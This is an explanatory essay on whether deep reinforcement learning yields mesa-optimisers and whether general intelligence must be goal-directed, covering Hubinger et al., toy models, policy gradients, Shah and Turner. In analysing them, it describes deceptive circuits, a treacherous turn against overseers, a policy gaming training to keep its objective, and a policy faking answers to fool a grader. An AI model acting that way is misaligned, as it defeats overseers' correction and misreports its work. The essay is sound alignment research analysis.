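# Does deep reinforcement learning produce mesa-optimisers, and must general intelligence be goal-directed?

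## The two claims and the terms they depend on

A mesa-optimiser is a trained machine-learning model that itself performs optimisation. When it acts, it searches among possible actions or plans for those that score well on an internal objective. The people who train the model choose the measure that guides training but not this internal objective, and the two can differ. AI safety researchers worry about this because a system that skilfully pursues the wrong objective may do more harm than one that simply makes mistakes.

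Two claims often appear together. The first is that current deep reinforcement learning, which trains neural networks by trial and error, may never produce a mesa-optimiser. The second is that any system with general intelligence must have goal-directed structure, however it was trained. General intelligence here means competence across roughly the range of tasks that people can handle, including unfamiliar ones.

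### Deep reinforcement learning in a maze

Suppose a simulated robot is in a maze on a grid. At every step it observes the squares around it and moves one square in one of four directions. Reaching a door earns a reward of 1, and every other step earns 0. Each run, called an episode, ends at the door or after a hundred steps, and the next episode uses a new maze. The policy is the rule that maps what the robot has observed so far to its next move. In deep reinforcement learning (deep RL), the policy is a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic whose results depend on many adjustable numbers called weights.

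At first the weights are random and the robot wanders. Now and then it reaches a door by luck. The training algorithm, usually some form of gradient descent, then nudges each weight in the direction that makes the moves of successful episodes more likely. After very many episodes the robot reaches doors reliably. Write θ for the weights, r_t for the reward at step t and T for the length of the episode. Training looks for the θ that makes

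J(θ) = E[r_1 + r_2 + … + r_T]

as large as possible, where E stands for the average over many mazes and over any randomness in the moves.

J depends only on the reward a policy collects, not on how the network chooses its moves. One network might have learned responses such as "turn left if there is a wall ahead and an opening on the left". This is a heuristic policy, which consists of stored responses and rules of thumb and doesn't compare options when it acts. Another network might build a map of the maze, trace several routes across it and take the one that ends at a door. If both networks reach doors equally often, J is the same for both.

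### Mesa-optimisers and their objectives

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) introduced the term "mesa-optimizer" for networks like the route-tracing one. It defines an optimiser as a system that internally searches possible outputs, plans, strategies or the like for those that score high on an objective function "explicitly represented within the system". The definition requires both the search and the explicit objective, and a system can have one without the other.

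The definition also concerns a system's internal structure, not its results. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle because a person compared ways of doing so while designing it, but no such comparison happens inside the cap. Image classifiers are generally similar. Gradient descent searches for weights that give few errors, and the resulting network simply maps a picture to a label.

If a trained network does search, there are two optimisers. The base optimiser is the training process, which searches over weights and selects them by the base objective, generally the expected reward J in RL. The mesa-optimiser is the network as a whole, not a small agent inside it. (Hubinger and colleagues took *mesa*, "below", as the Greek opposite of *meta*, "above".) Each time the network acts, it searches over candidate plans and picks the plan p with the highest O(predicted outcome of p), where O is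 the mesa-objective.

Hubinger and colleagues illustrate search inside a network with TreeQN, an RL system whose designers built in a tree search. TreeQN uses its own internal representation to predict where each action would lead, and where the actions after that would lead, then scores the options using these predictions. A mesa-optimiser would instead have acquired something similar through training alone.

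The objective O is not guaranteed to match the base objective. The same paper gives the example of a maze task in which every door happens to be red during training, so "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward in every episode. In new mazes with blue doors and with red objects that are not doors, the trained robot may still go to the doors, or it may go just as skilfully to the red objects. In the second case, the paper calls the mesa-optimiser pseudo-aligned, meaning that its objective matched the base objective on the training data but does not reliably match it on new data.

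The robot's movement towards red objects does not establish that it is a mesa-optimiser, because a heuristic policy that turns towards any patch of red would do much the same in simple mazes. An observer can infer a system's behavioural objective from its actions. Hubinger and colleagues define this as the objective that perfect inverse reinforcement learning (a technique for working back from actions to a reward function) would recover. Arguably everything has a behavioural objective. The bottle cap's is "1 if the cap does what it in fact does, 0 otherwise", which is accurate but uninformative. A system has a mesa-objective only if it is running a search that uses that objective.

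The paper's other illustration is biological evolution, though it says the analogy would not survive close scrutiny. Evolution selects organisms roughly for genetic fitness. Plants carry out heuristics that selection has already tuned. Human brains also plan, and they plan for ends of their own, as when someone decides not to have children. By this account, humans are mesa-optimisers. The essay *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* instead holds that many humans are goal-directed but have no goal "baked into the brain" by which they choose actions. If the essay is right, humans, the clearest example of general intelligence, do not meet the 2019 definition because they lack an explicit objective. The claim that general intelligence requires mesa-optimisation, read strictly, would then be false.

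A looser definition causes the opposite problem. Some researchers have treated almost any fast learning as a kind of search. A generally intelligent system must learn fast, so under this definition it is automatically a mesa-optimiser, and no experiment could count against the claim. Researchers have also disagreed about whether one common form of deep RL is rudimentary optimisation. In this design, the network estimates the reward that will follow each available move, and the program takes the move with the highest estimate. But programmers wrote the step that picks the highest estimate, so it cannot show that training has produced a search. Evidence of a learned search would have to come from how the network produces the estimates, which might be by forecasting consequences or by recalling which moves were rewarded before.

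Hubinger told the podcast AXRP (2021) that terms evolve and other people might use these differently; the aim was to give a clear reference for what they mean in the paper. Much of the later disagreement comes from people using "search" in wider and narrower senses. In the useful middle sense, learned search is a procedure, acquired in training, that generates and compares possible actions or plans, and it need not involve a lasting goal.

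### Goal-directedness

Whether a system is a mesa-optimiser depends on what happens inside it, while whether it is goal-directed depends on how it behaves, especially in new situations. *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* explains the idea with two players of tic-tac-toe. One uses the board and the rules to run minimax, an algorithm that follows every line of play to its end, assumes the opponent will always choose the reply that is worst for the player, and picks the move with the best guaranteed result. The other looks up its moves in a table that covers every position. Tic-tac-toe has only a few thousand positions, so such a table is easy to make, and the two players can make the same moves in every game.

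Suppose the rules then change so that three in a row loses. The minimax player computes the new best moves and still plays perfectly, while the table player keeps making the old moves and loses to any reasonably sensible opponent. Assuming that each player was trying to win would have correctly predicted how the minimax player responded to the change, but not how the table player did. Their earlier games could not have revealed this difference.

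The example depends on the minimax player reading the rules. Suppose its programmer had instead hard-coded "three of my marks in a row is a win", and the table recorded this player's moves. In the reversed game, the searching player would still aim for three in a row, the table would produce exactly the same moves, and both would lose. A four-by-four board would distinguish them, because the searching player could still look for ways to line up its marks, while the table would have no entries for the new positions. A system can fail under new rules because it has no goal or because it has kept its old one, so an experiment that relies on new situations has to choose them carefully.

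The essay proposes that a system is goal-directed if one can predict its behaviour in new circumstances by asking what would best achieve some particular goal. "Human well-being" should count as a goal here, but "follow this exact policy" should not, because then the table player and the bottle cap would qualify as goal-directed. The essay acknowledges that it has no theoretical way to draw this line. It also argues that search over actions is neither necessary nor sufficient for goal-directedness. Its examples are humans, who have goals without a built-in objective, and an agent that searches without a goal by examining the possible actions and selecting those whose names begin with the letter A.

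How well a goal predicts behaviour also depends on what else the observer knows. The essay mentions OpenAI Five, a system that learned the video game Dota 2 by playing against copies of itself. Someone who knows this can guess that the system never met certain tricks in training, such as a player standing still to turn invisible, and will probably handle them badly. An observer could not predict this weakness just by assuming that the system is trying to win. People may therefore describe a system as pursuing a goal mainly because they do not yet understand how it works. To call a system goal-directed in a substantive sense, one has to show that the goal predicts its behaviour better than rival explanations do.

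### Four propositions in one exchange

Both claims appear in a single reply in an online discussion about whether people will build goal-directed AI. The discussion started from an essay's argument that, because RL agents train in separate episodes, one should expect them to be goal-directed only over the current episode. A reader doubted this, pointing out that training searches over weights and does not choose an algorithm directly. The reader argued that a model that had come to optimise for some X because X brought reward might therefore never learn to disregard X in future episodes.

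The writer replied that it was not clear the deep RL of the time would produce a mesa-optimiser at all. It could happen, but the writer wanted to see an argument that it was likely. The writer added that there was probably a stronger case that any general intelligence people build will need to be a mesa-optimiser, and therefore goal-directed. The writer also said that a mesa-optimiser with longer-range goals might spend a whole training episode learning and making money for later use, collect no reward, and so lose out to models whose goals covered only the current episode.

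Neither claim comes with an argument there, and both are hedged. They are compatible, since one is about what a particular training method tends to produce and the other is about what any general system must contain. A forecast by the alignment researcher Rohin Shah gives an idea of how the two can fit together in one person's thinking. In an August 2019 interview with AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, he put the chance of artificial general intelligence within two decades at about 50%, a figure he called very uncertain. He put the chance that it would then come through essentially current techniques at 30–40%, and the chance that a system arriving in that way would be a mesa-optimiser at about 70%. The chance of all three is therefore 10–14%. On the 70% estimate, general intelligence that arrived this way would probably be a mesa-optimiser, but the chance of an exception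 is far too high to support the word "must".

The exchange runs together four propositions that can be true or false separately:

1. Deep RL produces networks that carry out learned search.
2. The search serves a stable objective, the same one from situation to situation.
3. That objective reaches beyond the end of the episode.
4. General competence is impossible without both learned search and a stable objective.

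Search can exist without a stable objective. The minimax player that reads the rules will aim for three in a row under one set of rules and avoid it under another. An RL network could plan routes to whatever target its input specifies, and have no target when the input is blank. Hubinger and colleagues assume that search provides enough structure to expect coherent objectives, but they say in a footnote that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for such objectives. The reply's inference from mesa-optimiser to goal-directed depends on that assumption.

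A stable objective can also be limited to what happens within an episode. *IID vs Myopia* gives a reason to expect this in episodic settings, where a model doesn't need to learn a strategy that spans several episodes because such a strategy brings no benefit. The post also corrects its author's earlier treatment of "episodic" and "myopic" as the same thing. They differ because an episode can be long. If one episode were a year of running a company, a policy could plan months ahead without considering anything after the year ended.

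This pressure applies only where a longer-range objective changes what the model does in training. The money-making model loses reward, so training selects against it. But suppose a maze robot's objective is "reach doors", with no time limit, and nothing it does in one maze can affect the next. It behaves exactly like a robot whose objective is "reach doors before this maze ends" and collects the same reward, so the reward gives gradient descent no basis for favouring one over the other. The reader's doubt still applies in cases like this one. Which objective a network would learn depends on other things, such as which is simpler for it to represent.

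Unlike the other propositions, the one about general competence claims that something is impossible, namely general competence without a stable objective. *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, an essay on treating intelligent agents as rational choosers, distinguishes two arguments for expecting goal-directed AI. One infers goals from intelligence alone. The other starts from people, who have goals and will want machines that help to achieve them. This second argument may well show that goal-directed systems are coming, but it doesn't show that every generally competent system must be goal-directed. A single generally competent system without a stable objective would refute the proposition, but finding goal-directed systems can't prove it, however many there are. The claim about learned search is that deep RL can produce it, so one clear case would establish the claim,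 and failing to find search in a hundred networks would not settle the question.

### Four tests for the evidence

Good performance is weak evidence that a system is a mesa-optimiser or is goal-directed, because a lookup table and a search algorithm can play the same game. Four tests give stronger evidence, and the maze robot example shows what each would involve.

To test whether a system represents alternatives, researchers can train a probe, a small separate model, to read information from a network's internal activity. If a probe recovers the route a robot is about to take, the network encodes the robot's next moves in advance, but a heuristic policy might do that too. Better evidence would be finding routes that the network evaluates but the robot does not take.

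If the network ranks the possibilities it represents, then when two routes to the door are open, some internal quantity should favour the one the robot goes on to choose. If a wall then closes that route, the quantity should fall before the robot turns round. Without such a ranking, the network may represent several possibilities, as a map does, while a simpler rule picks the move.

A probe can find information that the network never uses, so the experimenter changes the internal activity directly and checks whether behaviour changes as predicted. For instance, the experimenter might lower the value attached to the left-hand route. If the robot then takes the next-best route, the ranking was guiding its choice. If it merely becomes clumsy, the edit may have damaged something else.

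The blue doors and the reversed rules test whether the same objective steers behaviour in new situations. A network can pass the other three tests and still fail this one if it searches competently for one thing in training mazes but for nothing in particular elsewhere. Even if the maze robot passed, we would not know whether its objective extends beyond the episode. Testing that requires a new situation in which the robot can give up a door in this maze to reach more doors in later ones.

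## When training favours search over stored responses

Training selects networks for the reward they collect, so a learned search is likely to appear only if it collects more reward than stored responses would, or if gradient descent finds it more easily. Hubinger and colleagues relied on theory to predict the conditions under which this would happen, because they thought mesa-optimisation would occur mainly in systems more advanced than those of 2019, and because researchers could not yet look inside a network well enough to recognise it. Their central argument uses a small mathematical model of how the work of finding good actions is divided between training and the trained network.

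### Bits of optimisation power

Suppose only one in 1,024 possible policies performs well enough at a task. Finding such a policy means halving the range of candidates ten times, since 2^10 = 1,024, which Hubinger and colleagues would count as ten bits of optimisation power. They hypothesise that any given level of performance requires some minimum number of bits. Training can supply bits in advance by tuning the network's responses, and the network can supply them itself by comparing actions once it is in a particular situation.

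Gradient descent adjusts weights a little at a time, so it isn't obvious how many halvings it performs. One participant in the discussion below *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, the online version of this part of the paper, suggested using the fraction q of all possible weight settings that would do at least as well as the one training found. Training has then supplied −log₂ q bits. Because there are infinitely many weight settings, this also requires a convention for measuring a fraction of them. The bits are a bookkeeping device for the argument, and no one can simply read them off a training run.

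### The model and a worked example

The model assumes an environment made up of N different instances, such as N mazes, each of which needs a completely different policy. Training can supply P bits in total, a number roughly proportional to the number of training steps. Building a network that can supply x bits of its own in each instance costs f(x) of those bits. The remaining P − f(x) bits go into tuning responses, and training has to spread them over all N instances. The network's search runs afresh in each maze, so it delivers its full x bits every time. The total for each instance is therefore

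B(x) = (P − f(x))/N + x

and the model assumes that training arrives at the x that makes B(x) largest, with f(x) no greater than P. One more bit of search costs about f′(x) bits of training, where f′ is the slope of f. Without that extra search, training would need N bits to improve every instance by one bit. More search is therefore worthwhile as long as f′(x) is less than N.

The paper leaves f unspecified. For illustration, let P = 10,000 and f(x) = x², so that each additional bit of search takes more of P than the last. The slope of f is 2x, so the best x is N/2. This holds up to x = 100, where building the search uses all of P.

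| Instances (N) | Bits per instance from training | Bits per instance from search | Total | Total with no search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 495 | 10 | 505 | 500 |
| 100 | 75 | 50 | 125 | 100 |
| 200 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| 2,000 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 5 |

With 20 instances, the best network searches, but this improves the total by only 1%. Tuned responses produce almost all of the total, so a researcher who examined this network might reasonably call it a heuristic policy. Search and tuned responses contribute equally at about 115 instances. At 200, the best network relies entirely on search and does twice as well as a network without search.

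These figures depend on the choice of f. If every bit of search took the same amount c of the budget, the best network would have no search when N was below c and would put the whole budget into search when N was above c. With either choice of f, more varied environments favour more search. Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with "many questionable simplifying assumptions", and two of those assumptions matter a great deal.

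### Heuristics that instances share

The model assumes that nothing the network learns in one maze helps it in another. In practice, a rule such as "don't go back into a dead end" helps in all of them. Suppose that 200 mazes fall into 20 families of ten, and that one set of responses works for a whole family. Training then spreads its bits over 20 families instead of 200 mazes. The best x falls from 100 to 10, and the network goes from relying wholly on search to hardly using it. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that N is vague for this reason. Environments can share broad features but differ in details, and it may be unclear which of two has the larger N.

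The model also omits general heuristics, which, like search, training can build once and use everywhere. Suppose training can use h² of P to build general heuristics worth h bits in every instance. The total becomes (P − x² − h²)/N + x + h. With 200 instances, the best choice is about 71 bits of each, so search supplies half the bits where it previously supplied all of them. If general heuristics take less of P to build than search does, search's share is smaller still. A varied environment therefore favours general mechanisms, and search is only one of them. A comment on *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization* gives the example of GPT-2, an early language model that handled many tasks with a single policy of predicting the next piece of text. Adding tasks of that kind makes what training has already built more useful.

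Some tasks have no useful patterns. Another commenter described a game that starts with a string of characters. On each turn the player adds an A or a B, and the program replaces the result with its SHA-256 hash, a scrambled string that changes unpredictably with any change to the input. After ten turns, the player wins if the first bit of the string is 1. In the one-player version with a random starting string, about half of the 1,024 possible sequences of moves win. A player who guesses wins about half the time, while one who computes the results of ten different sequences will find a winning one about 99.9% of the time. No rule of thumb is likely to help. The commenter was replying to someone who had claimed that heuristics alone can reach any level of performance. That person agreed that the game was an exception and limited the claim to "realistic" tasks, but admitted they couldn't define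 the term.

The disagreement therefore depends on how much reusable structure real tasks contain. The best programs for chess, Go and shogi combined a learned network with a tree search written by programmers, and Hubinger and colleagues took this as evidence that these games already had too many positions for tuned responses alone. Their critic expected that a large enough set of heuristics would play chess well without tree search.

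### What a searcher needs to know

The model also assumes that f(x), the effort needed to build a searcher, doesn't depend on the number of instances. Hubinger and colleagues justify this by saying that optimisation is a general procedure that looks much the same everywhere. A commenter called the justification "blatantly false" unless the only optimisers that count are idealised ones with unlimited computing power. A practical searcher needs knowledge of its domain to avoid wasting time on hopeless options, and training has to supply that knowledge.

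The commenter's example is the satisfiability problem, which asks whether some choice of true or false for each variable meets a list of conditions. Fast methods exist if no condition involves more than two variables. With three or more variables per condition, computer scientists know of no method that is fast in every case. A searcher designed for the easier two-variable version therefore gets far more done than a general searcher in the same computing time, but only on those easier problems.

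Suppose the optimisation needed to produce a searcher grows in proportion to the number of instances, so that f(x) = x² × N/20. With 20 instances, this is the same as before. With 200, the best x is still 10, and the total is 55 bits, against 50 with no search. Extra variety no longer favours more search. One of the paper's authors replied that the optimisation needed to produce a searcher obviously varies somewhat with the environment, but probably less than the amount of optimisation that different environments require. The commenter had the opposite intuition, and neither offered measurements.

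Search also needs accurate predictions. To compare plans, a policy needs information about which actions are available, what each would lead to and how good the results would be. Programmers can supply the rules in chess, but when a network has to learn the consequences of its actions, its search may pick the plan whose outcome it has overestimated most. The predictions are also likely to be least accurate in unfamiliar situations, where search is supposed to help most.

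### Compression and simplicity

Learned search could be an advantage even when a network is trained on a single problem. For example, a network might receive a map of one very long maze and have to output a path through it. A list of every turn gets longer with the maze, whereas a program that finds a path through any maze can be a few lines long. If training favours short descriptions, it may produce the general path-finder, even though it used only one maze. The search program is then a compressed form of all the responses it would generate. Compression needs some regularity, however, and Hubinger and colleagues note that it would hardly help a classifier trained on random noise.

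Most training methods favour simplicity to some degree. Developers may penalise large weights or make different parts of a network share the same ones. Networks also tend to fit simple functions to their data without these measures. But a procedure that is short in a programming language may not be simple for gradient descent to encode in a network's weights. In a 2021 interview on the AXRP podcast, Hubinger said he did not know how simple search is in that sense. He guessed that it isn't very hard to encode, but added that researchers understood the relevant biases poorly.

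Biological evolution selects DNA, a comparatively short set of instructions from which a brain grows, and this favours compact procedures. Gradient descent sets each weight directly, so it has no comparable bottleneck. The human brain is therefore weaker evidence that deep RL would also produce search.

### Running time, capacity and memory

A lookup table is enormous but answers almost at once, while a searcher can be compact but has to generate and compare options each time it acts. A penalty on running time therefore favours models whose responses were worked out during training. Hubinger and colleagues expect penalties on description length to favour mesa-optimisers and penalties on running time to disfavour them.

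A penalty on running time could also make any mesa-optimisers that arise less aligned with the base objective. Humans, for example, care directly about food and pain and don't calculate how each meal or injury will affect the number of their descendants. Such proxies save a great deal of thinking. A training process that penalises computation might likewise favour a network that pursues something easy to recognise and usually linked to reward, even if it gets somewhat less reward.

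An ordinary network does a fixed amount of computation each time it produces an output. Its layers run one after another, so their number limits how many steps a search can take. A wide network with few layers can store many responses but has few steps in which to generate options and then refine them. Memory relaxes this limit, because a recurrent network, which carries information from one time step to the next, can save a partial plan and continue working on it later.

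Capacity, the range of procedures a network can represent, is harder to assess. A network too small to contain a search procedure can't learn one, so Hubinger and colleagues expect greater capacity to make mesa-optimisers more likely. The kind of capacity matters too, since a table that learns each response separately will never search, however large it is. But a bigger network also has room for more heuristics. The critic who doubted the need for search in chess suspected that if a network did contain a tree search, a larger network trained the same way would not. Hubinger and colleagues partly agree about small networks, since they argue that limited capacity pushes training to get more performance from compact policies. Researchers could test the two sides' differing predictions by training networks of several sizes on the same task and looking for search in each.

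### Reaching a searcher in small steps

Even if search would earn the most reward, training might never produce it, because gradient descent moves in small steps that each tend to improve performance. Hubinger and colleagues call a learned procedure reachable if a path of roughly continuous improvement leads to it. The model above leaves out reachability, because it compares finished networks on the assumption that training can select the best one.

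To plan a route, the maze robot needs to predict where a move would lead, keep several possible routes distinct, judge which is best and act on the result. If it can generate routes but can't yet judge them, acting on them may be worse than following its old rules. If so, gradient descent would weaken the unfinished search before the missing part could develop.

The parts of a search may also be useful separately. Predicting the next square helps a robot avoid walls even if it never plans, and judging how close it is to a door helps it choose single moves. If each part earns some reward before the others exist, training can assemble a search gradually. Hubinger and colleagues suggested that a significant portion of an optimisation algorithm might have to be in place before any benefit appeared, but they ran no experiment to test this. There is now a proof that RL can learn depth-first search,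 a simple kind of search, under particular assumptions.

Larger networks may also make search more likely to emerge. On the AXRP podcast, Hubinger mentioned the lottery ticket hypothesis, which holds that a large untrained network already contains, by chance, smaller networks close to a good solution, and that training strengthens those. A larger network contains far more of these smaller networks, and one of them might be close to a search procedure. It is not known whether even very large networks contain a usable search procedure at the start of training.

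### Modelling people

Many training environments contain people or text written by people, and people often plan. A network that predicts them well may need some mechanism for representing planning. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that the network could reuse that mechanism for its own planning. They also suggest that predicting human judgement might require the network to contain something similar to it, including motives for preferring one decision to another.

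These are separate routes to mesa-optimisation, and both are speculative. One commenter objected to the idea of reuse, pointing out that being able to reason about photosynthesis doesn't enable a system to photosynthesise. Arithmetic is a closer comparison, but understanding its rules may still use different machinery from doing a sum. A network could also contain a planner that it uses only to forecast what other people will do, while it chooses its own actions by rules of thumb. That planner would not make the policy as a whole an optimiser.

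The idea that a network would learn to reason as people do applies mainly when the network is trained to reproduce human behaviour. Another participant in the discussion found the idea more plausible for distinctively human work, such as writing fiction or judging criminal cases, than for most other objectives. It has little relevance to a robot that learns alone in a maze, but more to language models, which first learn to predict human writing.

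### The minimal-circuit conjecture

If penalties on computation discourage search, a strong enough penalty might rule it out. Hubinger and colleagues express this idea as a conjecture about Boolean circuits. A Boolean circuit passes yes-or-no inputs through simple components called gates, such as AND, OR and NOT, without any loops. Its size is the number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest chain of gates from an input to the output. They conjecture that neither the smallest nor the shallowest circuit that solves a problem can be a mesa-optimiser, though they call this speculative.

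Intuitively, deliberation wastes gates, because if a circuit compares several options and always outputs "left", a smaller circuit could output "left" directly. Storing answers works less well when they vary across a huge number of inputs, because the circuit needs gates for every stored answer, including those it doesn't use for a given input.

A circuit could find the lowest point of a bowl-shaped curve, given as input, by storing the answers or by moving downhill step by step. A circuit that stores the answers grows with the number of possible curves, while one that steps downhill can use the same procedure for all of them, so it seems likely to be smaller for a large enough family of curves. If stepping downhill counts as search, that would be evidence against the conjecture. It wouldn't be a refutation, because some direct formula might be smaller than either, and it is notoriously difficult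 to prove that no smaller circuit exists for a problem.

Depth gives the conjecture more support. For any problem with n yes-or-no inputs, a circuit can act as a lookup table, checking simultaneously for every combination of inputs that should produce a "yes". This takes up to about 2^n × n gates, but the depth is only about n + log₂ n. With 100 inputs, the depth is about 107, although the number of gates could exceed 10^30. The shallowest circuit for a problem is never deeper than this lookup table, so it can't carry out very long chains of deliberation. It could still compare many options in parallel, so this doesn't prove the conjecture either.

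Later work on the conjecture focused on deceptive circuits, which here means circuits that perform well in general but behave harmfully on some inputs. The argument starts with a set of tasks such as "classify this picture, given these labelled examples". It assumes that the smallest circuit able to reach a certain average score on them works by training a model on the examples and then running that model. The tasks can be merged into a single task that presents one of them at random. A circuit has the same average score on the merged task as on the original set, so the same circuit is the smallest for both. If its internal training produces a deceptive model for even one of the original tasks, the smallest circuit for the merged task is also deceptive.

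The reasoning is valid, but it assumes that a smallest circuit does search, which the conjecture denies. It shows what would follow if the conjecture were false, but does not settle whether it is. This implies that penalising computation would not guarantee safety, since a model found by a fast method need not be fast or harmless.

Ordinary deep RL doesn't select for minimal circuits. Developers fix the network's size and depth before training, which limits how much search it can perform, but training usually doesn't penalise the network for using all the computation available.

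### Long reasoning at run time

Hubinger and colleagues expected many systems of 2019 to rely mainly on heuristics because developers spent far more computation on training a model than on running it, so it seemed better to do most of the work in advance. Since late 2024, however, developers have increasingly used RL to train language models that write out long reasoning before they answer.

Long reasoning relaxes the limits on both a language model's running time and its memory. The model produces text in small pieces called tokens, running the network once for each token and then adding that token to its input. If a network has 100 layers and writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning, up to a million layers can run in sequence before it answers, compared with 100 for a single token. The model can also use the text as memory, recording an option, rejecting it and returning to an earlier one.

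Training such a model still takes vastly more computation than any one answer, so the comparison in the original premise still holds. But that comparison may not be what matters. Hubinger told AXRP that more computation at run time in itself makes mesa-optimisation more likely, and he thought more computation in training would too. His reason for the point about training was double descent, in which a network's errors on new data fall, rise and then fall again as training continues. He took this to mean that long training selects a simpler network from among the many that fit the data, and he expected simpler networks to be more likely to search. That expectation depends on search being simple to encode in weights, and he had said he did not know whether it is.

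In the worked example, if limited running time holds search to 20 bits and there are 200 instances, the best network gets 48 bits from training and 20 from search, a total of 68. If longer reasoning raises the limit to 100 bits, the total rises to 100, all of it from search. With 20 instances, raising the limit changes nothing, because the best network uses only 10 bits of search. If P then increases a hundredfold, search still supplies 10 bits, but training supplies 49,995. In this model, longer running time allows more search, but the extra search helps only if the environment is varied enough, and more training can reduce search's share of the total.

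A model can also reason at length without searching, by following a familiar method step by step and considering no alternatives, as a person does in long division. In other systems, programmers build in the search by having the model produce many answers and a separate program select the one that scores best. Hubinger and colleagues expected such built-in search to reduce the advantage of the network learning to search internally.

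## The case that deep RL yields habits and not optimisers

The simplest argument against mesa-optimisers in deep RL comes from what a single training step does. When an action leads to reward, the step makes that action more likely in similar situations, much as practice gives an animal a habit. The training program never gives the policy an objective.

### One policy-gradient step

Policy-gradient methods are RL algorithms that adjust a policy's weights directly. After each episode, the simplest of them adds this to the weights:

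α × R × (g_1 + g_2 + … + g_T), where g_t = ∇ log π(a_t | s_t)

Here π(a_t | s_t) is the probability that the policy gave to the action it took at step t, given what it had observed. The gradient ∇ is the direction of change in the weights that raises the logarithm of that probability fastest. R is the total reward for the episode, and the learning rate α controls the size of the update. The update raises the probability of the actions taken in the episode, and raises it more when the total reward was higher.

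We can see this in a policy with only two actions. It has one weight for each action, z_1 and z_2, and the probability of the first action is p_1 = e^(z_1) / (e^(z_1) + e^(z_2)). Both weights start at 0, so each action has probability 0.5. The policy takes the first action and receives a reward of 1. The learning rate is 1, and there is no baseline (a typical reward that many algorithms subtract from R). The gradient of log p_1 is 1 − p_1 for the first weight and −(1 − p_1) for the second, so the new weights are 0.5 and −0.5. The probability of the first action is now 1/(1 + e^(−1)), or about 0.73. A second reward of 1 for the same action would raise it to about 0.82. A reward of 0 would have left the weights unchanged.

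The reward appears in this calculation only as a multiplier in the training program. The policy consists of two weights and a rule for turning them into probabilities, and contains no record of the reward. If the developers stopped giving rewards and left the weights alone, the policy would still take the first action 73% of the time. The same is true of a large network that receives observations and outputs probabilities. Many algorithms also train a second network, called a critic, to predict reward and so supply the baseline, but developers can discard the critic when training ends.

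A large network could still come to represent reward if that helped it choose rewarded actions. The update neither requires nor prevents this. Like the expected reward J, it takes no account of how the policy chose its action. If the maze robot chose its move by tracing three routes and taking the shortest, the update would make that move more likely, possibly by strengthening the route-tracing. The comparison with habits therefore describes what training does to actions, but doesn't settle whether a stored response or a search produces them.

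### Shah's doubts about RL

In 2019 Rohin Shah gave several reasons to doubt that RL as then practised led to long-term goal-directed agents. The agents it produced learned to replay behaviour that had worked before, and they typically failed outside the situations they had trained in. To Shah this did not look like a search for the best action. He concluded that one shouldn't expect such agents to make a "treacherous turn", in which a system behaves well until it is able to turn on its overseers, since they would have no past treachery to replay. He granted that the mathematics of RL suggests otherwise, because the formal problem is to choose actions that maximise expected total reward. He also guessed that, of the approaches then known, RL was the most likely to exceed human performance.

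He also expected episodic training to limit an agent's goals to the current episode, and he thought that for a job with long episodes, such as chief executive, training data would take too long to collect. The standard method would be to write a reward function for running a company well, try many ways of running one, and learn from the results. If each episode lasted a year and training needed 10,000 of them, training on a hundred companies at once would take a century.

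Shah considered one way round this, in which an agent learns a model of the world from fragments of a chief executive's work and uses it to plan over the whole job. He called the position tenable but did not expect the approach to work, because the learned model would have to generalise well. He thought people would probably need something other than plain deep RL to train an artificial chief executive, and that the result might not be goal-directed. He said he would not be surprised if someone found such a method.

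If the argument about data is right, plain deep RL will struggle to produce any competent long-range agent, whether or not it is a mesa-optimiser. A chief executive that relied on heuristics would need as many company-years of training as one that planned, and perhaps more. Poor generalisation is more relevant, but it is ambiguous evidence, since a policy that searches with an inaccurate world model will also fail in unfamiliar situations.

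### Saving reward for later episodes

A trading game with 100 moves per episode illustrates the argument from episodes. On each move, the policy can either spend a coin for a reward of 1 or bank it for a later episode. A policy that always spends earns 100, and one that banks 30 coins earns 70. With a baseline of 85, the update weights the first policy's moves by +15 and the second's by −15, so spending becomes more common and banking rarer.

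Training would discourage banking even if the coins came back with interest. The extra reward would arrive in the next episode and multiply the gradients of that episode's moves, so the earlier decision to bank would get no credit for it. A policy that pursued wealth over many episodes would therefore tend to lose its saving behaviour.

This works only if the policy has chances to save during training and takes them. The maze robot has no such chances. Rare chances make little difference. If a chance to save one coin came up once in 10,000 episodes, taking it would lower the average reward by 0.0001, which would be hard to detect among the random variations of training.

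More speculatively, a policy that had a long-range objective and understood how training worked might collect as much reward as it could now so that training would not change its objective. It would earn as much reward as a policy with no interest in later episodes. But training would have to produce both the objective and the understanding before this strategy could work.

The argument gives good reason to expect that trained policies won't sacrifice reward in situations like those in training. It gives much weaker grounds for predicting what a policy would do the first time it could save something for later, and it has no bearing on whether the policy searches within an episode.

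### Whether a policy pursues reward

A related argument concerns what objective an agent would have if training gave it one. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), the alignment researcher Alex Turner disputes the common assumption that a sufficiently intelligent RL agent would pursue reward itself. He calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably prefers reward without completing the task to completing the task without reward. He predicts that deep RL agents will generally not be reward optimisers.

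In Turner's main example, a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. While the robot does this, its network is processing rubbish, bins and arm movements, so training mostly strengthens its responses to those things. Later the robot learns that the button changes its weights. Turner sees no reason for it to seize the button, since training has shaped its choices around putting rubbish in bins. Pressing the button would also train it to keep pressing the button instead of picking up rubbish.

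RL provably arrives at the policy that collects the most reward under certain conditions, but Turner argues that those conditions fail in the real world. One method with such a proof, value iteration, keeps a table of every possible state and passes the value of a rewarding state back to the states that lead to it. If an extremely rewarding drug existed on the other side of the world, the agent would eventually travel there to get it. A real robot can't explore so thoroughly, and one that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself.

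A common objection is that training selects for high reward and so must produce agents that want reward. Turner replies that evolution selected for genetic fitness without producing animals that pursue it. Selecting for reward also selects for whatever always accompanies it, such as doors and redness in the maze with red doors.

One reader agreed in the comments that learned policies are probably not pure optimisers of anything, but replied that gradient descent would often favour pursuing reward. The reader argued that reward and task completion rarely coincide perfectly, so a system with a sophisticated understanding of the world will tend to earn more by choosing the actions it expects to be rewarded than by trying to complete the task. For example, suppose two policies can each complete 80 of 100 tasks, and the grading program would accept a fake answer on 10 of the remaining 20. The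 policy that tries to complete tasks earns 80 and the one that predicts what the grader will reward earns 90, so training would favour the second. With a perfect grader, both would earn 80 and the second would have no advantage.

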